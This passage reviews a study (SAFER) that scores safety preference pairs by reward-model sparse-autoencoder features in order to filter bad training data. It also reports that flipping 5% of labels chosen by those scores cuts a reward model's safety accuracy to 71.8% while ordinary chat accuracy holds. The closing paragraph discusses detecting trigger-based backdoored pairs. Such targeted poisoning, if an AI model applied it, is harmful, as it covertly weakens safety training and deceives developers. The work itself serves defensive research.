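A developer who still has the training data could use a reward model's features to look for bad preference pairs. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and identified 32 safety-related features, using GPT-4o to judge what each feature represented. They used these features to score each pair by how much safer the chosen answer appeared than the rejected one.

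Shi and colleagues cleaned the data by removing the pairs with the lowest scores, then trained new reward models. Removing 4% of the pairs worked best. Accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. These gains are small, and chance could account for part of the improvement, since the smaller model's accuracy varied between 91.2% and 93.0% when the researchers removed pairs at random instead.

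Using the scores to choose which labels to flip had a much larger effect. Flipping 5% of the labels this way lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 71.8% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary chat. Random flips at the same rate had almost no effect on safety accuracy. The features therefore identify pairs that strongly influence what a reward model learns about safety, which could help an attacker as well as a defender.

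None of these experiments used a trigger, so they do not show whether the method can find backdoored pairs. The method might avoid the main weakness of loss filtering, which tends to keep poisoned pairs once the reward model has learned the backdoor. Some of the model's internal features may still indicate that the chosen answer in such a pair is harmful. If so, the pairs in Rando and Tramèr's attack would have low safety scores, and the filter would remove them early. If the trigger also changes the safety features, the filter could miss these pairs. Researchers could check this by scoring the same flipped pairs with and without the trigger on Rando and Tramèr's published model.
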